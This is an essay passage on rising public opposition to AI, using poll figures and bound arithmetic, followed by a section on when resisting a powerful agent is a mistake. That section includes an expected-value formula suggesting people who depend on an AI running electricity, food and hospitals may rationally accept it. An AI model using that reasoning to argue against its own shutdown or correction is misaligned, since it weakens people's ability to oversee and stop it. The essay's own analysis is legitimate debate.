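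Opposition to AI seems to have risen along with its use, which suggests that using AI does not make people accept it. Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) found that 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Among users, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. Landymore's *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (2026) likewise reports record use alongside overwhelmingly negative views.

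National trends don't show whether heavier users oppose AI less than other people do. Using AI might soften people's views while news about job losses hardens everyone's. None of the polls described here reports opposition separately for heavy and light users, but we can work out some limits for weekly users. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% said AI was bad for society. If 65% of adults use AI weekly, at least 22% of adults must be in both groups, because 65 + 57 is 22 more than 100. So at least a third of weekly users think AI is bad for society, and the share could be as high as 88% if everyone who thinks so is a weekly user. These limits are approximate because the two surveys were five months apart.

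These poll results rule out the idea that regular use nearly always produces approval, but users could still be less opposed than non-users, equally opposed or more opposed. Age offers weak evidence. People under 30 tend to use AI more than their elders, and 65% of them said it was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. But young people may also worry more about finding a first job. Even a poll that separated heavy from light users would leave it unclear whether use changes people's views, because people who like AI presumably choose to use it more.

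ABC News also found that 50% of Americans thought AI was good for them personally, but only 42% thought it was good for society. Someone can hold both views, just as a commuter can be glad to have a car and wish the city had fewer of them. This combination makes resistance harder, because each person who gives up AI loses the benefit while everyone else's use continues. Laws avoid this problem by applying to everyone. But according to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), Americans want lawmakers to rein in AI and trust neither party to do it.

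### When resistance is the mistake

Resistance is a mistake if the agent's goals are better than those of the people resisting it. In 1957 white residents of Little Rock, Arkansas, tried to keep nine black students out of a high school, and the federal government sent soldiers to escort the students in. The residents were wrong to resist this much more powerful agent.

Laurin's experiments are a milder example. Lower speed limits and a ban on using phones while driving probably save lives, so the people who rationalized the phone ban ended up with the more sensible attitude, even if for a poor reason. The experiments give us no reason to trust reactance more than rationalization.

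Resistance can also do more harm than good, even when the agent's goals are bad. In 2003 an American-led coalition overthrew Saddam Hussein, a murderous ruler. It then disbanded his army, and years of violence followed. If an AI system came to manage a country's electricity, food deliveries and hospitals, shutting it down suddenly might kill people who would have survived under it.

A rough calculation shows how dependence changes the decision to resist. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's goals are harmful, *q* the chance that resistance succeeds, *H* the harm that success would prevent, and *L* what people would lose by resisting, including the agent's benefits. Resistance is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *H* is greater than *L*. Suppose *p* is 20%, *q* is 50% and *H* is 100, so the expected benefit is 10. If *L* is 5, people should resist. If they wait until they can hardly manage without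 the agent and *L* has risen to 15, they should accept it, even though they have no new evidence that its goals are harmless. But if the harm would be permanent and *H* is 1,000, the expected benefit is 100 and they should still resist.

In the middle case, giving in is reasonable, but people would have done better to act earlier or to avoid becoming so dependent. That gives even people who endorse an agent's goals a reason to stay able to resist it, in case they are wrong or the goals change. Staying able to resist has drawbacks, however. A hospital that uses AI to read scans could have its doctors read some without help every month. This would preserve their skills, but it would take up their time, and they might miss a few tumours that the AI would have found.
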